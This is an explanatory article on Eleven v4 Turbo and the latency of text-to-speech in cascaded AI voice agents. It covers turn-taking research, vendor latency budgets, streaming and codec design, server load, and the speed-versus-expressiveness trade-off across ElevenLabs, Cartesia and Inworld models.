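# Eleven v4 Turbo and low-latency speech for AI voice agents

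## How a voice agent answers a caller, and where the delay arises

Eleven v4 Turbo is a text-to-speech (TTS) model, which turns written text into spoken audio. ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic voices, released it on 28 September 2026 alongside the slower Eleven v4. In *Eleven v4*, Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026) present Turbo as the version for live conversation and give its median time to first audio as about 100 ms.

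A voice agent is a program that holds a spoken conversation and can act for the caller, for example by booking an appointment. Most builders use a cascade, in which one model transcribes the caller's speech, a language model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech model speaks it. The alternative is a fused model, which takes in speech and produces speech without passing text between stages. Eleven v4 Turbo is the last stage of a cascade, so it can start only after the earlier stages have produced output.

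### One turn of a phone call

Suppose a caller to a dental practice asks, "Could you move me to Thursday?" Her last syllable travels over the phone network to a server, which buffers the audio briefly to smooth out irregularities in its arrival, then decodes it. Transcription began when she started speaking, so most of her sentence is already text.

The agent still has to decide when the caller has finished speaking, which is called turn detection. The simplest method is to wait for a fixed period of silence. Twilio, which connects software to the phone network and sees many such agents, puts the usual default at around 500 ms in *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)* (2025). A shorter wait makes the agent talk over people who pause to remember an order number. Newer detectors use a trained model that considers intonation and wording as well as silence. They usually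 react sooner, but when they wrongly expect the caller to go on, the caller has to wait for the full timeout. ElevenLabs' *Voice agent latency optimization* describes this decision as often the largest delay a builder can control. For example, waiting for 700 ms of silence adds 700 ms to every turn.

Next the language model reads the transcript and writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The speech model can begin before the reply is complete, and the delay depends heavily on how much text it waits for. Twilio's guide counts only the wait for the first token, while ElevenLabs' sample code holds the tokens back until a sentence ends. *Optimize latency*, from the documentation of Agora, which sells real-time audio software, gives both times for two turns of an actual conversation. In one turn, the first token came after 270 ms and the first full sentence after 482 ms.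 In the other, they came after 306 ms and 948 ms. Waiting for the end of the sentence would have added 642 ms in the slower turn, about six times the 106 ms that the speech model itself needed.

If the agent has to check whether Thursday is free, the language model calls a tool, such as the practice's calendar, and waits for the result before it writes the answer. Once the speech model receives text, it produces the first piece of audio, the server encodes it for the phone line, and the network carries it back to the caller.

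Some of these steps can overlap. LiveKit, a widely used framework for building cascades, starts the language model on a partial transcript by default (Campbell, 2026, *Understand and improve voice agent latency*). If the final transcript calls for a different reply, the system has to start again and saves no time.

### How much silence people leave, and what they make of more

Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, used video recordings of natural conversation to measure the time between yes/no questions and their answers in ten languages, from those of small indigenous communities to major world languages. The mean was 208 ms, with language averages from 7 ms in Japanese to 469 ms in Danish, according to the review *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. *The intersection of turn-taking and repair* reports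 that in Dutch the timing of these answers did not differ significantly from that of a random sample of turn changes, which is some evidence that the results are not specific to yes/no questions. A later study of 24 languages by Dingemanse and Liesenfeld, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found an average of only 59 ms. So 200 ms is a reasonable round number for the human gap, though the true average may be shorter.

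People manage this by preparing their answer while the other person is still talking. Levinson and Torreira (2015) point out in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* that planning even one word takes a speaker 600 ms or more, so listeners must predict where a turn will end. A plain cascade does most of its work after the caller has stopped talking. Staniszewski and Dabkowski write that Eleven v4 Turbo can respond faster than the average pause between two people. This is true of the speech model on its own, but the caller also has to wait for the rest of the cascade.

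A longer gap before an answer can suggest reluctance. In the recorded conversations that Levinson and Torreira review, an unqualified "yes" became less likely once the gap passed 300 ms, and gaps of 700 ms or more were associated with refusals and other unwelcome answers. In one phone call they reproduce, a man asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday and, after two seconds of silence, answers himself, "Probably not." In *How Long is Too Long?*, Kohtz and Niebuhr (2017) played 28 German listeners a request, a pause and then an agreement. The longer the pause, the less willing the person agreeing sounded, particularly beyond 600 ms.

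Delay on a phone line has a similar effect, and callers tend to blame the other person for it. Schoenenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Why are you so slow?*, added delays of up to 1,200 ms to calls between people. Participants rated the other person as less attentive and less conscientious, but did not rate the quality of the call any lower. Callers may not judge a machine in the same way.

*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment with AI agents. Participants in virtual reality talked freely with nine characters that answered after 1.5, 4.0 or 6.5 seconds. Longer delays worsened people's ratings, and waits beyond 4 seconds were the hardest to tolerate. A thinking gesture with a spoken filler such as "Hmm, let's see..." made the agents seem quicker, while a loading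 icon with a sound made no significant difference. The system itself needed 1.5 seconds to answer, so the experiment does not show whether callers notice a drop from, say, 1.1 seconds to 1.0, the sort of gain a faster speech model offers.

### What the latency figures measure

Vendors use "latency" for several intervals, and much confusion comes from comparing one with another. Four of them matter for Eleven v4 Turbo.

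| Measure | The clock starts when | The clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Inference latency | the speech model receives the text | the model produces its first audio |
| Time to first byte (TTFB) | the application sends the request | the first piece of audio data arrives |
| Time to first audio (TTFA) | the application sends the text | the first audible speech begins, after any silence at the start of the audio |
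| Response delay | the caller finishes her last word | she hears the agent's first word |

On the timeline of a call, the first three all fall near the end of the fourth. They can still differ a lot among themselves. ElevenLabs' *Understanding latency* gives about 75 ms of inference for short inputs to its Flash models, an older family built for speed. The network round trip adds 20 to 200 ms. An audio player in an app commonly holds back another 500 ms of sound to prevent stuttering, so a user can wait well over half a second for a "75 ms" model. (A phone line has no such player, though phone platforms keep smaller buffers of their own.)

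The terms are also used inconsistently. *Understanding latency* measures time to first audio from the application's request, while *Voice agent latency optimization*, from the same company, measures it from when the caller stops speaking, which makes it the same as response delay.

These figures also vary from one request to the next, so careful vendors report both the median and the P95, the value that 95% of requests stay below. Twilio reports a median of 491 ms and a P95 of 713 ms for ConversationRelay, its service for running the audio side of a voice agent. The P95 deserves more attention than it usually gets, because one turn in twenty is slower than that. If slow turns occur independently, a call of twenty turns has a 64% chance of containing at least one.

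### Twilio's budget, stage by stage

In November 2025 Twilio published targets for the median response delay of a newly launched cascade, measured from when the caller stops speaking to when she hears the reply.

| Stage | Target (ms) |
|---|---|
| Caller's device to the edge of the phone platform | 40 |
| Inbound buffer | 30 |
| Decoding | 25 |
| Speech recognition, including turn detection | 350 |
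| Language model, to its first token | 375 |
| Text-to-speech, to its first byte | 100 |
| Outbound buffer | 30 |
| Remainder, without separate figures | 165 |
| **Total** | **1,115** |

The stages with figures add up to 950 ms. Twilio also mentions re-encoding, the trip back to the caller, and hops of about 10 ms each between services. It counts at least eight hops per response, or 80 ms. If re-encoding and the return trip take as long as decoding and the inbound trip, they add another 65 ms. That leaves 20 ms of the total unexplained, which is small enough to ignore because the figures are rounded.

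The 350 ms for recognition has to cover both transcription and turn detection, which run in parallel, so an agent that waits for the default 500 ms of silence exceeds it. Twilio also sets upper limits of 500 ms for recognition, 750 ms for the language model, 250 ms for speech and 1,400 ms overall. The three stage limits add up to 1,500 ms, so an agent that reached all three would exceed the overall limit.

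If every earlier stage meets its target, the speech model receives its first text roughly 850 ms after the caller stops speaking. A faster speech model cannot reduce this delay, which is already about four times the average gap between speakers in human conversation.

Twilio describes these numbers as starting benchmarks for a simple agent, excluding tool calls and long reasoning. Independent measurements are considerably higher. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) used a program to play the same recorded lines of a truck carrier to several agents and time their answers from the listener's side. Without the phone network, two cascades that used ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5 as the voice took a median of 2,616 ms and 3,090 ms to give a real answer, not counting fillers. A tool call added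 0.9 to 1.1 seconds. The frameworks' own latency figures were 9% and 22% lower than the listener's wait, because the frameworks start timing when the software detects that the caller has stopped speaking and finish when it releases the reply, before the audio reaches the listener.

*VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen voice systems on simulated calls to an electricity company's billing line. Median response delays ranged from 1.62 to 5.28 seconds, with ElevenLabs' system at 2.18. A cascade built with the Pipecat framework and the language model GPT-4.1 mini took 1.96 seconds, whereas the same pairing took 2.616 seconds in the Spanish test. Differences in set-up and measurement can evidently change the result by more than half a second, which is several times the speech model's whole allowance. The Pipecat cascade was the third fastest of the fourteen systems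 but completed the fewest calls.

### The speech model's share

Text-to-speech takes 100 of the 1,115 ms in Twilio's budget, or 9%. Other budgets give different shares.

| Budget | Whole delay (ms) | Text-to-speech (ms) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twilio, target | 1,115 | 100 | 9% |
| ElevenLabs, median | 680 | 110 | 16% |
| Agora, every stage at its fastest | 1,620 | 100 | 6% |
| Agora, every stage at its slowest | 3,290 | 350 | 11% |

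Agora's totals are the sums of the typical ranges it publishes for each stage. They are much larger than ElevenLabs's 680 ms mainly because Agora assumes a silence rule of 640 ms, which brings audio processing alone to at least 720 ms. ElevenLabs allows 120 ms for capturing the audio and detecting the end of the turn, and 250 ms for the language model. It gives these numbers as illustrations for an agent with servers close to the user, so its 680 ms better represents a good case than a typical one.

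ElevenLabs also gives a P95 of 1,560 ms for the whole cascade, including 220 ms for speech. It adds up the P95 of each stage to get this total, which overstates the delay unless all the stages tend to be slow in the same turn. Speech made up an even smaller share of the wait in the Spanish test, about 4% if Flash v2.5 took the 110 ms that ElevenLabs budgets for it.

If the speech model takes *t* milliseconds and the other stages together take *r*, the speech model accounts for *t* / (*t* + *r*) of the delay. In Twilio's budget, *r* is 1,015 ms. Halving that with quicker turn detection and a quicker language model would raise the share of a 100 ms speech model from 9% to 16%, and that of a 250 ms model, Twilio's upper limit, from 20% to 33%. The delay from a slow, expressive voice is therefore fairly easy to miss in a slow agent but becomes a real obstacle when the other stages are quick.

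For most cascades, though, more time can be saved outside the speech stage. Cutting that stage from 100 ms to 50 ms would shorten Twilio's response delay by about 4%, while avoiding a single tool call in the Spanish test saved about a second. Twilio advises builders to pick the voice that feels right even if it adds a few milliseconds, arguing that an expressive voice seems faster to the listener than a flat one. That is plausible, but the guide gives no measurement to support it.

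## 2023–2024: smaller models and streamed audio cut the delay

ElevenLabs released Turbo v2, its first model built for speed, on 9 November 2023, according to Plushcap's *The highly anticipated Turbo v2 has arrived*. ElevenLabs' announcement, *Turbo v2 is here!*, gives the model's latency as about 400 ms, less than half that of the company's first-generation models. If the other stages ran at Twilio's targets, a speech model with that latency would still account for 28% of the response delay.

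Turbo v2 spoke only English. ElevenLabs said it was no lower in quality than Multilingual v2, a slower model that covers 29 languages. Turbo v2 could also produce audio in the 8 kHz format that phone lines use, which made it even faster.

ElevenLabs released Turbo v2.5 on 19 July 2024, extending its fast tier to 32 languages, including Vietnamese, Hungarian and Norwegian, which none of its earlier models supported. In *Introducing Turbo v2.5*, the company claims that speech generation is 25% faster in English and three times as fast in the other languages. The latter comparison is presumably with Multilingual v2, since Turbo v2 supported only English. ElevenLabs' help page *Do you offer an AI model for conversational purposes or for chatbots?* lists the new model's latency as around 300 ms, which is consistent with a 25% cut from 400 ms.

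On 19 December 2024 ElevenLabs (2024) announced Flash, the family with 75 ms of inference latency. It came in an English version, Flash v2, and a 32-language version, Flash v2.5. ElevenLabs' *Meet Flash* acknowledges that Flash has slightly less quality and emotional depth than Turbo. To save time, Flash v2.5 also skips text normalization by default, the step that rewrites digits and symbols as spoken words. It can therefore garble phone numbers, dates and prices. ElevenLabs' *Models* advises builders to have the language model write these out in words first, or to switch normalization back on and accept the delay.

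The fall from 300 ms to 75 ms looks larger than it was. Vapi, which runs a platform for voice agents, timed 50 streaming requests to each model in June 2026, with the network included. Vapi's *ElevenLabs Turbo v2.5* gives medians of 265 ms for Turbo v2.5 and 197 ms for Flash v2.5. Flash was faster by 68 ms, whereas the advertised figures suggest 225 ms. ElevenLabs never defined the older figure, which may have included steps that the newer one leaves out. The company may also have sped up Turbo after its launch. (It has since restated Flash v2.5's own figure as about 100 ms.)

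ElevenLabs now lists both Turbo models as deprecated and recommends Flash in every case, saying the two families are "functionally equivalent" except that Flash has lower latency. This seems to conflict with its launch post for Flash and with its help page *What models do you offer and what is the difference between them?*, which recommends Turbo v2.5 to customers willing to wait longer for a better voice. Listeners in Vapi's blind tests also preferred Turbo v2.5. A builder who moved from Turbo to Flash probably gained some speed and lost a little expressiveness.

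### Streaming in both directions

A smaller model makes each step of generating speech faster. Streaming sends audio in pieces while the model is still generating the rest, so the caller waits only for the first piece before playback starts. If a model needs 0.31 seconds to generate each second of speech, a caller without streaming waits about 1.6 seconds before hearing any of a five-second reply. Streaming can cut that wait to about a tenth of a second.

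Text can also arrive in pieces. ElevenLabs' *Reducing Latency*, an older guide for developers, recommends a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that text and audio can flow both ways. The application sends each word as the language model generates it.

### From text to the first sound

ElevenLabs has not published the architecture of any of these models, and says only that Flash's speed comes from smaller models and "more aggressive approximations". The mechanism described here therefore comes from open research, and Flash may differ in the details. This section uses Qwen3-TTS as its example because Alibaba's Qwen Team released the weights and published timings for each stage in the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026).

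Suppose the dental practice's agent has to say, "Thursday at ten is free." Qwen3-TTS first splits the text into tokens, as a language model does. Some other models convert the text into phonemes, the individual sounds of speech.

The model then has to produce audio. A typical digital recording of speech contains 24,000 samples per second, which is a lot to predict one by one, so the model predicts a compressed version. The compression comes from a codec, which is a pair of networks trained together. An encoder turns speech into a short series of codes, and a decoder turns the codes back into speech. In the faster of the two Qwen3-TTS designs, a frame of 16 codes stands for 80 ms of audio, so one second of speech takes 12.5 frames. The first code in each frame mostly captures what the voice is saying, and the other 15 add acoustic detail, such as the voice's timbre. The main network, which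 the Qwen Team built on one of its language models, predicts the first code from the text and the frames so far, and a smaller module predicts the rest.

Finally, the decoder turns the frames into a waveform. It uses only the frames generated so far, so it can output audio immediately while the main network generates the next frame.

For the version with 1.7 billion parameters, the Qwen Team measured 101 ms from text to the first packet of audio, 97 ms for predicting the codes and 4 ms for decoding them. The packet holds four frames, or 320 ms of speech. From then on the model needs about 21 ms to predict each frame and 4 ms to decode it. (The Qwen Team labels the 21 ms as the time for a whole packet, but its other figures add up only if it covers one frame.)

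### The first 80 ms, and keeping up afterwards

These timings are enough to work out how soon the first 80 ms of audio could be ready. Predicting four frames takes 4 × 21 = 84 ms, which leaves 13 of the 97 ms for reading the text. If the server sent the first frame by itself, it would be ready after 13 + 21 + 4 = 38 ms. In general,

first audio = *p* + *n* × *c* + *d*

where *p* is the time to read the text, *n* the number of frames in the first piece, *c* the time to predict one frame and *d* the time to decode the piece. With *n* = 4 the formula gives back the 101 ms.

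Once the audio is playing, the model has to finish each frame before the previous one ends. If the first frame starts playing at 38 ms and lasts 80 ms, the second has to be ready by 118 ms. In this example, the model finishes it at 63 ms, which is 55 ms early. The lead grows by 55 ms with every frame, so the tenth is ready 495 ms early. That lead can absorb a brief delay on the server or the network.

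If each frame took 100 ms to generate instead of 25, the first sound would still come quickly, after a little over 100 ms, but there would then be a 20 ms gap after every frame. To play a four-second reply without gaps, the player would have to wait about 1.1 seconds before starting. A model that generates more slowly than real time therefore loses most of the benefit of a fast start.

The same condition holds for pieces of any length. *VoxServe* (Kamahori, Kadekodi and colleagues, 2026) gives it as *t*ᵢ₊₁ − *t*₁ ≤ *C*₁ + … + *C*ᵢ, where *t*ᵢ is the moment piece *i* arrives and *C*ᵢ is how long it plays. Each new piece must arrive before the listener has heard everything delivered so far. Researchers usually summarize a model's speed as its real-time factor, the generation time divided by the duration of the audio. For Qwen3-TTS this is 25 / 80, or 0.31. If the factor is above 1, playback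 will eventually stall.

Software optimisation can speed up a speech model without changing its network. In *VoXtream*, Torgashov, Henter and Skantze (2025) ran their model on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU. Before compilation, it produced the first audio after 171 ms and had a real-time factor of 1.00, meaning it generated speech only as fast as the speech played, with no margin. Compiling the network into faster code cut the delay to 102 ms and the real-time factor to 0.17.

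### Model size, token rate and the size of the first piece

ElevenLabs attributes Flash's speed partly to its small size, but size made little difference in the Qwen Team's tests. The 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-TTS took 97 ms to produce its first packet, only 4 ms less than the version almost three times as large.

The number of steps within each frame may matter more. Casanova, Kim and colleagues (*VoiceChat-TTS*, 2026) timed two models on the same RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. The larger Qwen3-TTS took 20.3 ms to predict and decode one 80 ms frame, close to the Qwen Team's own figure. VoiceChat-TTS, an Nvidia model with just under a billion parameters, took 9.6 ms. It generates the 31 codes in each frame through eight rounds of refinement instead of predicting them one after another. Casanova and colleagues did not test their design changes separately, so it is unclear how much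 this one contributed.

VoiceChat-TTS was less accurate than Qwen3-TTS. A speech recognizer misheard 2.0% of the words VoiceChat-TTS spoke, compared with 1.0% for Qwen3-TTS. Some of that gap may be unrelated to speed, because Nvidia also trained the model to stay silent while the caller talks and to stop when interrupted.

A lower token rate means fewer frames for each second of audio, but each frame must carry more information. The second Qwen3-TTS design uses 25 single-code tokens per second. It predicts each token in about 7 ms, so a second of speech takes 175 ms, compared with 263 ms for the 12.5-frame design. But its first packet takes longer, at 150 ms rather than 101 ms.

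The reason is its decoder, which cannot turn eight tokens into sound until it has the next eight. The main network therefore has to produce 16 tokens before anything can play, and the extra eight add 56 ms. Without them, the first packet would be ready after about 94 ms. The last stage of the decoder also needs 130 ms of look-ahead, so the first packet contains only 190 ms of speech.

Developers can partly choose how much audio to send first. The Qwen Team could have sent single frames, but it chose packets of four to reduce the server's scheduling work. A fast enough model can send far more and still start quickly. *TontaubeV1* (2026) describes a system that generates 40 frames before sending any audio. It then sends the first 35, or 2.8 seconds of audio, and holds back the last five, which it may still revise. On an RTX 5090, a high-end consumer GPU, it starts after about 200 ms because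 its real-time factor is only 0.08. In that test, however, the system had its text from the start, whereas in a live cascade the language model would first have to write enough text for about three seconds of speech.

### How far ahead the model must read

How a person says a word depends on what comes next, but a speech model that receives text one word at a time must generate each word without that context. Designers therefore often delay the audio until the model has received a little more text.

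Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CosyVoice 2*, describe an open model from Alibaba that alternates between the two streams: it reads five text tokens, produces 15 speech tokens, reads five more, and so on. At 25 speech tokens per second, each batch is 0.6 seconds of audio. They give the delay to the first piece as

*L* = *M* × (*d*ₗₘ + *d*_fm + *d*_voc)

where *M* is 15 and the three terms are the times that the main network, the network that converts its tokens into a spectrogram (a map of the sound's frequencies over time) and the waveform generator spend on one token. In a voice agent, the time the language model takes to write the first five text tokens comes on top. At 50 tokens per second, for instance, that would be another 100 ms. The spectrogram network is expensive because it refines its output in ten passes.

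The model can also look ahead. Du and colleagues trained it with four settings, ranging from past frames only to the whole utterance. More context improves the sound but lengthens the wait, so they suggest a short look-ahead for the first piece and a longer one afterwards, when there is already audio to play.

VoXtream avoids most of this waiting. It starts after the first word, produces one 80 ms frame at a time and uses later text only if it has already arrived. Torgashov, Henter and Skantze (2026) present its successor in *VoXtream2*. Across the two papers, they measured several open models that accept text word by word.

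| Model | GPU | Time to first packet (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2 | A100 | 1,643 |
| VoXtream, compiled | A100 | 102 |
| CosyVoice 2, with Nvidia's TensorRT optimizer | RTX 3090 | 837 |
| Kyutai-TTS | RTX 3090 | 277 |
| VoXtream2 | RTX 3090 | 74 |
| VoXtream2, compiled | RTX 3090 | 63 |

The RTX 3090 is a consumer card and weaker than the A100, so the improvement in CosyVoice 2 between the two papers must come from software. Kyutai-TTS is designed to delay its audio to collect more text, which explains much of its 277 ms. The winning model's developers reported all these times, which exclude network delay.

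Torgashov and colleagues also varied how many upcoming phonemes VoXtream2 needed before it could produce speech. In this test, they supplied text at ten words per second.

| Phonemes the model must see ahead | Word errors | Time to first packet (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.1% | 56 |
| 2 | 22.9% | 56 |
| 3 | 5.1% | 81 |
| 4 | 3.5% | 146 |
| 5 | 2.7% | 176 |

With one phoneme of look-ahead, the speech was unintelligible. Going from three phonemes to five roughly halved the errors but more than doubled the delay, because each additional word took 100 ms to arrive. The trade-off was smaller when text arrived faster. At 40 words per second, three phonemes gave 2.3% errors and a 75 ms delay. The model did best when it had the complete text from the start, with 1.4% errors and a 44 ms delay. In a voice agent, however, waiting for the complete text would take far longer than the time it saves.

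A well-designed model seems to lose little quality when it receives text word by word. In the first VoXtream paper, 40 listeners gave the same model an average naturalness rating of 51.8 out of 100 when it had the full text and 51.9 when the text arrived word by word. Word errors on one test set rose only from 3.6% to 3.8%. CosyVoice 2, which had the full text but streamed its audio, scored 60.6 in the same listening test. It was trained on almost 20 times as much speech, so its lead may come more from training data than from its slower design.

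### A busy server

Most of these timings come from a GPU serving one request at a time, which a commercial service can rarely afford. The larger 12.5-frame Qwen3-TTS took 101 ms to produce its first packet with one request, 195 ms with three simultaneous requests, and 333 ms with six. Over the same range, the 25-token version went from 150 ms to 523 ms, partly because its heavier decoder slowed down about sixfold.

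The load did much less harm once speech had started. At six requests, the 12.5-frame version still predicted a frame in 32 ms, well under the 80 ms that playback allows. Four frames account for 128 ms of the delay, so startup must have taken about 200 ms.

Serving software can exploit this difference. Kamahori and colleagues built a server that gives priority on the whole GPU to the first piece of each reply and to any later piece about to run late. Other pieces wait and go through the decoder in batches, because the listener still has audio to hear. On one H100 data-centre GPU, the server handled 48 new Qwen3-TTS requests per second while at least 90% of them began within 200 ms and never stalled. The best existing system handled 32. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) reports a similar result for another open model, with one H200 carrying 32 streams at once without stalls, at a real-time factor of 0.302.

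An overloaded server can also start a reply promptly and then fail to keep up. In the *VoxServe* tests, one rival system could complete about 25 requests per second. At 26, 99% of its replies still began within roughly 400 ms, but most of the later pieces of audio arrived too late and the speech broke up. A benchmark that times only the first piece would not measure these later delays.

Time a request spends in the queue adds to Flash's 75 ms. Customers can pay to shorten this wait with an enterprise account, which comes with higher limits on simultaneous requests and priority in the queue, according to ElevenLabs' *Latency optimization*.

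## 2025 to summer 2026: expressive speech moves into live conversation

With Flash, a developer could choose a voice and adjust its speed and stability, but had little control over how a particular line sounded. ElevenLabs addressed this with Eleven v3, released as a preview in June 2025. According to ElevenLabs' *Introducing Eleven v3 (alpha)*, users of its older models had good enough sound quality but struggled to get strong emotion, interruptions and believable back-and-forth between speakers.

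### What audio tags do

An audio tag is an instruction in square brackets placed in the text. The dental practice's agent might receive the line "[sighs] Thursday is full. [cheerfully] But I do have Friday at nine." The model performs the tags instead of reading them aloud. Tags can set an emotion ([excited]), a manner of speaking ([whispers]), a sound ([laughs]) or an accent ([french accent]), and a writer can put several in a row. Eleven v3 also covers more than 70 languages and can generate a conversation between several speakers who interrupt each other.

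In a live call, the language model has to write the tags along with its reply, whereas a narrator can place them by hand and listen to the result. The builder therefore uses the system prompt, the agent's standing instructions, to tell the model when to use them. ElevenLabs' *Expressive mode*, a guide that now covers Eleven v4 Turbo, suggests [laughs] for moments of humour and [slow] for important information. Each tag affects roughly the next four or five words, and then the voice returns to normal. To keep the voice calm throughout a complaint, the guide recommends a general instruction in the system prompt, such as answering frustrated callers in a reassuring tone.

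Tags also add a little delay. If a reply opens with a three-token tag and the language model writes 50 tokens per second, the first word to be spoken arrives 60 ms later.

### Why v3 was too slow for a phone call

ElevenLabs advised against using the preview in live conversation because of its latency and reliability, and recommended Turbo v2.5 or Flash instead. The preview also needed more careful prompting than earlier models. A voice agent on a live call can't discard a bad take and generate another, as an audiobook producer can, because the caller hears the first one.

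Eleven v3 reached the API on 20 August 2025, and ElevenLabs took it out of alpha on 2 February 2026, describing it as more stable, more accurate and faster. Some other companies date the general release to 14 March. Reeve reports in *Eleven v3 is Now Generally Available* that users preferred the new version to the preview 72% of the time. On an internal test of numbers, symbols and special notation in eight languages, the error rate fell from 15.3% to 4.9%. Errors fell from 16.9% to 0.6% on phone numbers, and from 45.6% to 3.9% on web and email addresses. Support agents often read out these details, so the gains would have been useful on phone calls if the model had been fast enough.

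Vapi's *ElevenLabs Eleven v3* reports a latency of 758 ms for v3 in the June 2026 tests that gave Flash v2.5 a median of 197 ms. Both figures measure the time to the first byte, including network time. If every other stage ran at Twilio's target, a 758 ms speech model would bring the response delay to 1,773 ms and account for 43% of it.

ElevenLabs attributes the delay to a larger model and a "higher-fidelity voice codec". In the formula for the first sound, *p* + *n* × *c* + *d*, a larger network increases the time to read the text (*p*) and to predict each frame (*c*). A codec that preserves more of the recording may need more codes per frame (raising *c*), more frames per second (raising *n*) or a heavier decoder (raising *d*). ElevenLabs has not said which of these applies to v3.

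### The claim that the trade-off was permanent

In the spring of 2026, ElevenLabs' guide to latency called the choice between Flash and Eleven v3 "a genuine tradeoff, not a technical limitation that will eventually go away". According to the guide, the company had deliberately designed Flash to give up some quality for speed, and v3 to do more computation to produce richer, more emotional speech. Because v3's quality came from that additional computation, there was "no way to get Eleven v3 quality at Flash speeds". The guide advised customers who needed both to use Flash with the best available voices, which it described as the upper limit of what was "currently achievable".

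The word "currently" qualifies the claim, since a limit on what is achievable now may change. But part of the argument follows from computation. On the same GPU, with the same software and design, a model that does more arithmetic per frame takes longer to process each one. If the extra arithmetic also improves the voice, a company can nearly always get a better voice by accepting slower generation.

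More computation does not necessarily lengthen the caller's wait in proportion, because only the work done before the first piece of audio delays the start. If every step in the faster Qwen3-TTS design took three times as long, it would need 39 ms to read the text, 63 ms to predict a frame and 12 ms to decode it. With the usual first packet of four frames, the caller would wait 39 + 4 × 63 + 12 = 303 ms. If the server sent the first frame alone, the wait would be 114 ms, slightly more than the original model's 101 ms. Each later frame would take 75 ms to produce and 80 ms to play, so the speech would keep up, but with little margin for a busy server. The extra computation would then mostly raise the cost of each call, because each GPU could handle far fewer calls.

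The argument also assumes that software and models don't improve. Faster software alone can shorten the delay, as compiling did for VoXtream. Better training data can improve a voice without adding computation when the model generates speech, and developers can train a small model to imitate a larger one. ElevenLabs' own models were evidence that speed and expression could improve together. v3 was both more expressive and faster than the older Multilingual v2, for which Vapi measured 1,006 ms, although ElevenLabs had designed neither for live use.

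The guide was probably right that some trade-off between speed and quality will persist, because whatever improves a fast model can usually improve a slow one too. The prediction that no model would match v3's quality at Flash's speed was much weaker, since its only support was the products on sale at the time.

Inworld, a rival seller of speech models, immediately objected in *ElevenLabs v3 Is Now GA. Here's What Developers Should Know* (2026) that the argument held for ElevenLabs' architecture but not for every architecture. Its counterexample was its own TTS-1.5 Max, which at the time ranked above v3 in a public blind vote and started speaking in about 200 ms. But according to Inworld's own comparison table, the model spoke 15 languages and had no emotion control, so its rank could not show that a fast model could whisper or sigh on request.

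Inworld also wrote that it had no separate models for quality and for speed, but it was selling two, Max and Mini, which had the same trade-off on a smaller scale. According to Inworld's *Realtime TTS API*, Mini took a median of about 100 ms and Max about 200 ms, and listeners ranked Max higher.

### Eleven v3 Conversational

By then ElevenLabs had released its own compromise, Eleven v3 Conversational, which its latency guide did not mention. The model came out on 10 February 2026 as part of Expressive Mode, a set of upgrades to the company's voice agents (Verma, 2026, *ElevenLabs Launches Expressive Mode for Voice AI Agents*). It kept the audio tags and the 70 or more languages.

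ElevenLabs' *Introducing Expressive Mode for ElevenAgents* describes the model as built on v3 and optimized for live dialogue, but doesn't explain how the company made it faster or how this affected quality. The model also tracks the conversation across turns, so it can speak more calmly to a caller who has been worried from the start. With Flash, builders shaped the tone mainly by choosing a voice and writing the system prompt.

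The launch post contains no latency figure. When customers asked whether Expressive Mode added latency, ElevenLabs replied that it used fast components, such as the company's transcription model, but did not address the speech model's own delay. ElevenLabs' current model list gives a median latency of about 165 ms for v3 Conversational and about 100 ms for Flash v2.5, excluding the network and the customer's application. The additional 65 ms would lengthen the response delay in Twilio's budget by about 6%, a small increase that is worthwhile if callers notice the difference in the voice.

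The model had other limits. ElevenLabs first offered it only inside ElevenAgents, its platform for building voice agents, so a company with its own cascade could not simply swap it in for Flash. Builders also lost manual control of speed and stability, which the model now adjusted to suit the emotional context. That account comes from GoTranscript's *How ElevenLabs Expressive Mode Makes Agents Sound Human (Full Transcript)*, a summary of an ElevenLabs training video. The summary also recommends that builders set the tags in the dashboard to avoid problems if they later switch to another speech model.

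ElevenLabs still directed developers who needed the fastest responses to a model other than v3 Conversational. In August 2026, Limebear's *Interaction models* recommended v3 Conversational for expressive dialogue and Flash "when latency is the priority". Seven weeks before Eleven v4 Turbo, customers still had to choose between expressiveness and the lowest latency, although both models were usable on a call.

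### Cartesia and Inworld claim both

Cartesia, which sells speech models for voice agents, considers the conflict between speed and naturalness "largely architectural in origin, not inevitable". Its product page *Sonic 3.5* describes a model with a latency under 90 ms, 42 languages and "real emotional range", and dates the stable version to 4 May 2026. The page does not specify whether the 90 ms is a median or a stricter percentile. Cartesia's model family page, *Sonic*, calls it "model latency", so the figure excludes network delay.

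Cartesia attributes its speed to state space models. A transformer, the design behind most language models, processes the whole preceding sequence at each step, so each step takes more computation as the sequence grows. A state space model keeps a fixed-size summary instead, so each step takes about the same amount. This helps on long sequences and lets a server handle more calls at once. It should matter less for how quickly a short reply starts, unless the model must first process a long recording or conversation. Cartesia offers no comparison with an equally large transformer trained on the same data, so it is hard to tell how much of its speed comes from the architecture.

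By default, Sonic infers the emotion from the text, and developers can insert laughter with a tag. For agents, Cartesia recommends stable, pleasant and realistic voices, which it has found work better.

Inworld went further on expression with a speech model that takes directions in ordinary English, such as "speak sadly, as if something bad just happened". Its predecessor offered at most a fixed set of emotions. Inworld's *Realtime TTS-2* (2026) announced the new model as a research preview on 5 May 2026. The model can also use the sound of the caller's earlier turns. In a typical cascade, the speech model receives only text, so a trembling voice and a cheerful one produce the same input if the words match. Inworld's Realtime API, which runs the whole cascade over one connection, also gives the speech model the recording.

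Inworld's tags also last longer than ElevenLabs'. Since 6 August 2026, an instruction applies until the text contains another one or the tag [reset], according to Inworld's *TTS release notes*. A builder can set the tone of a whole reply with one tag, but an agent told to whisper will keep whispering if the builder forgets to end the instruction.

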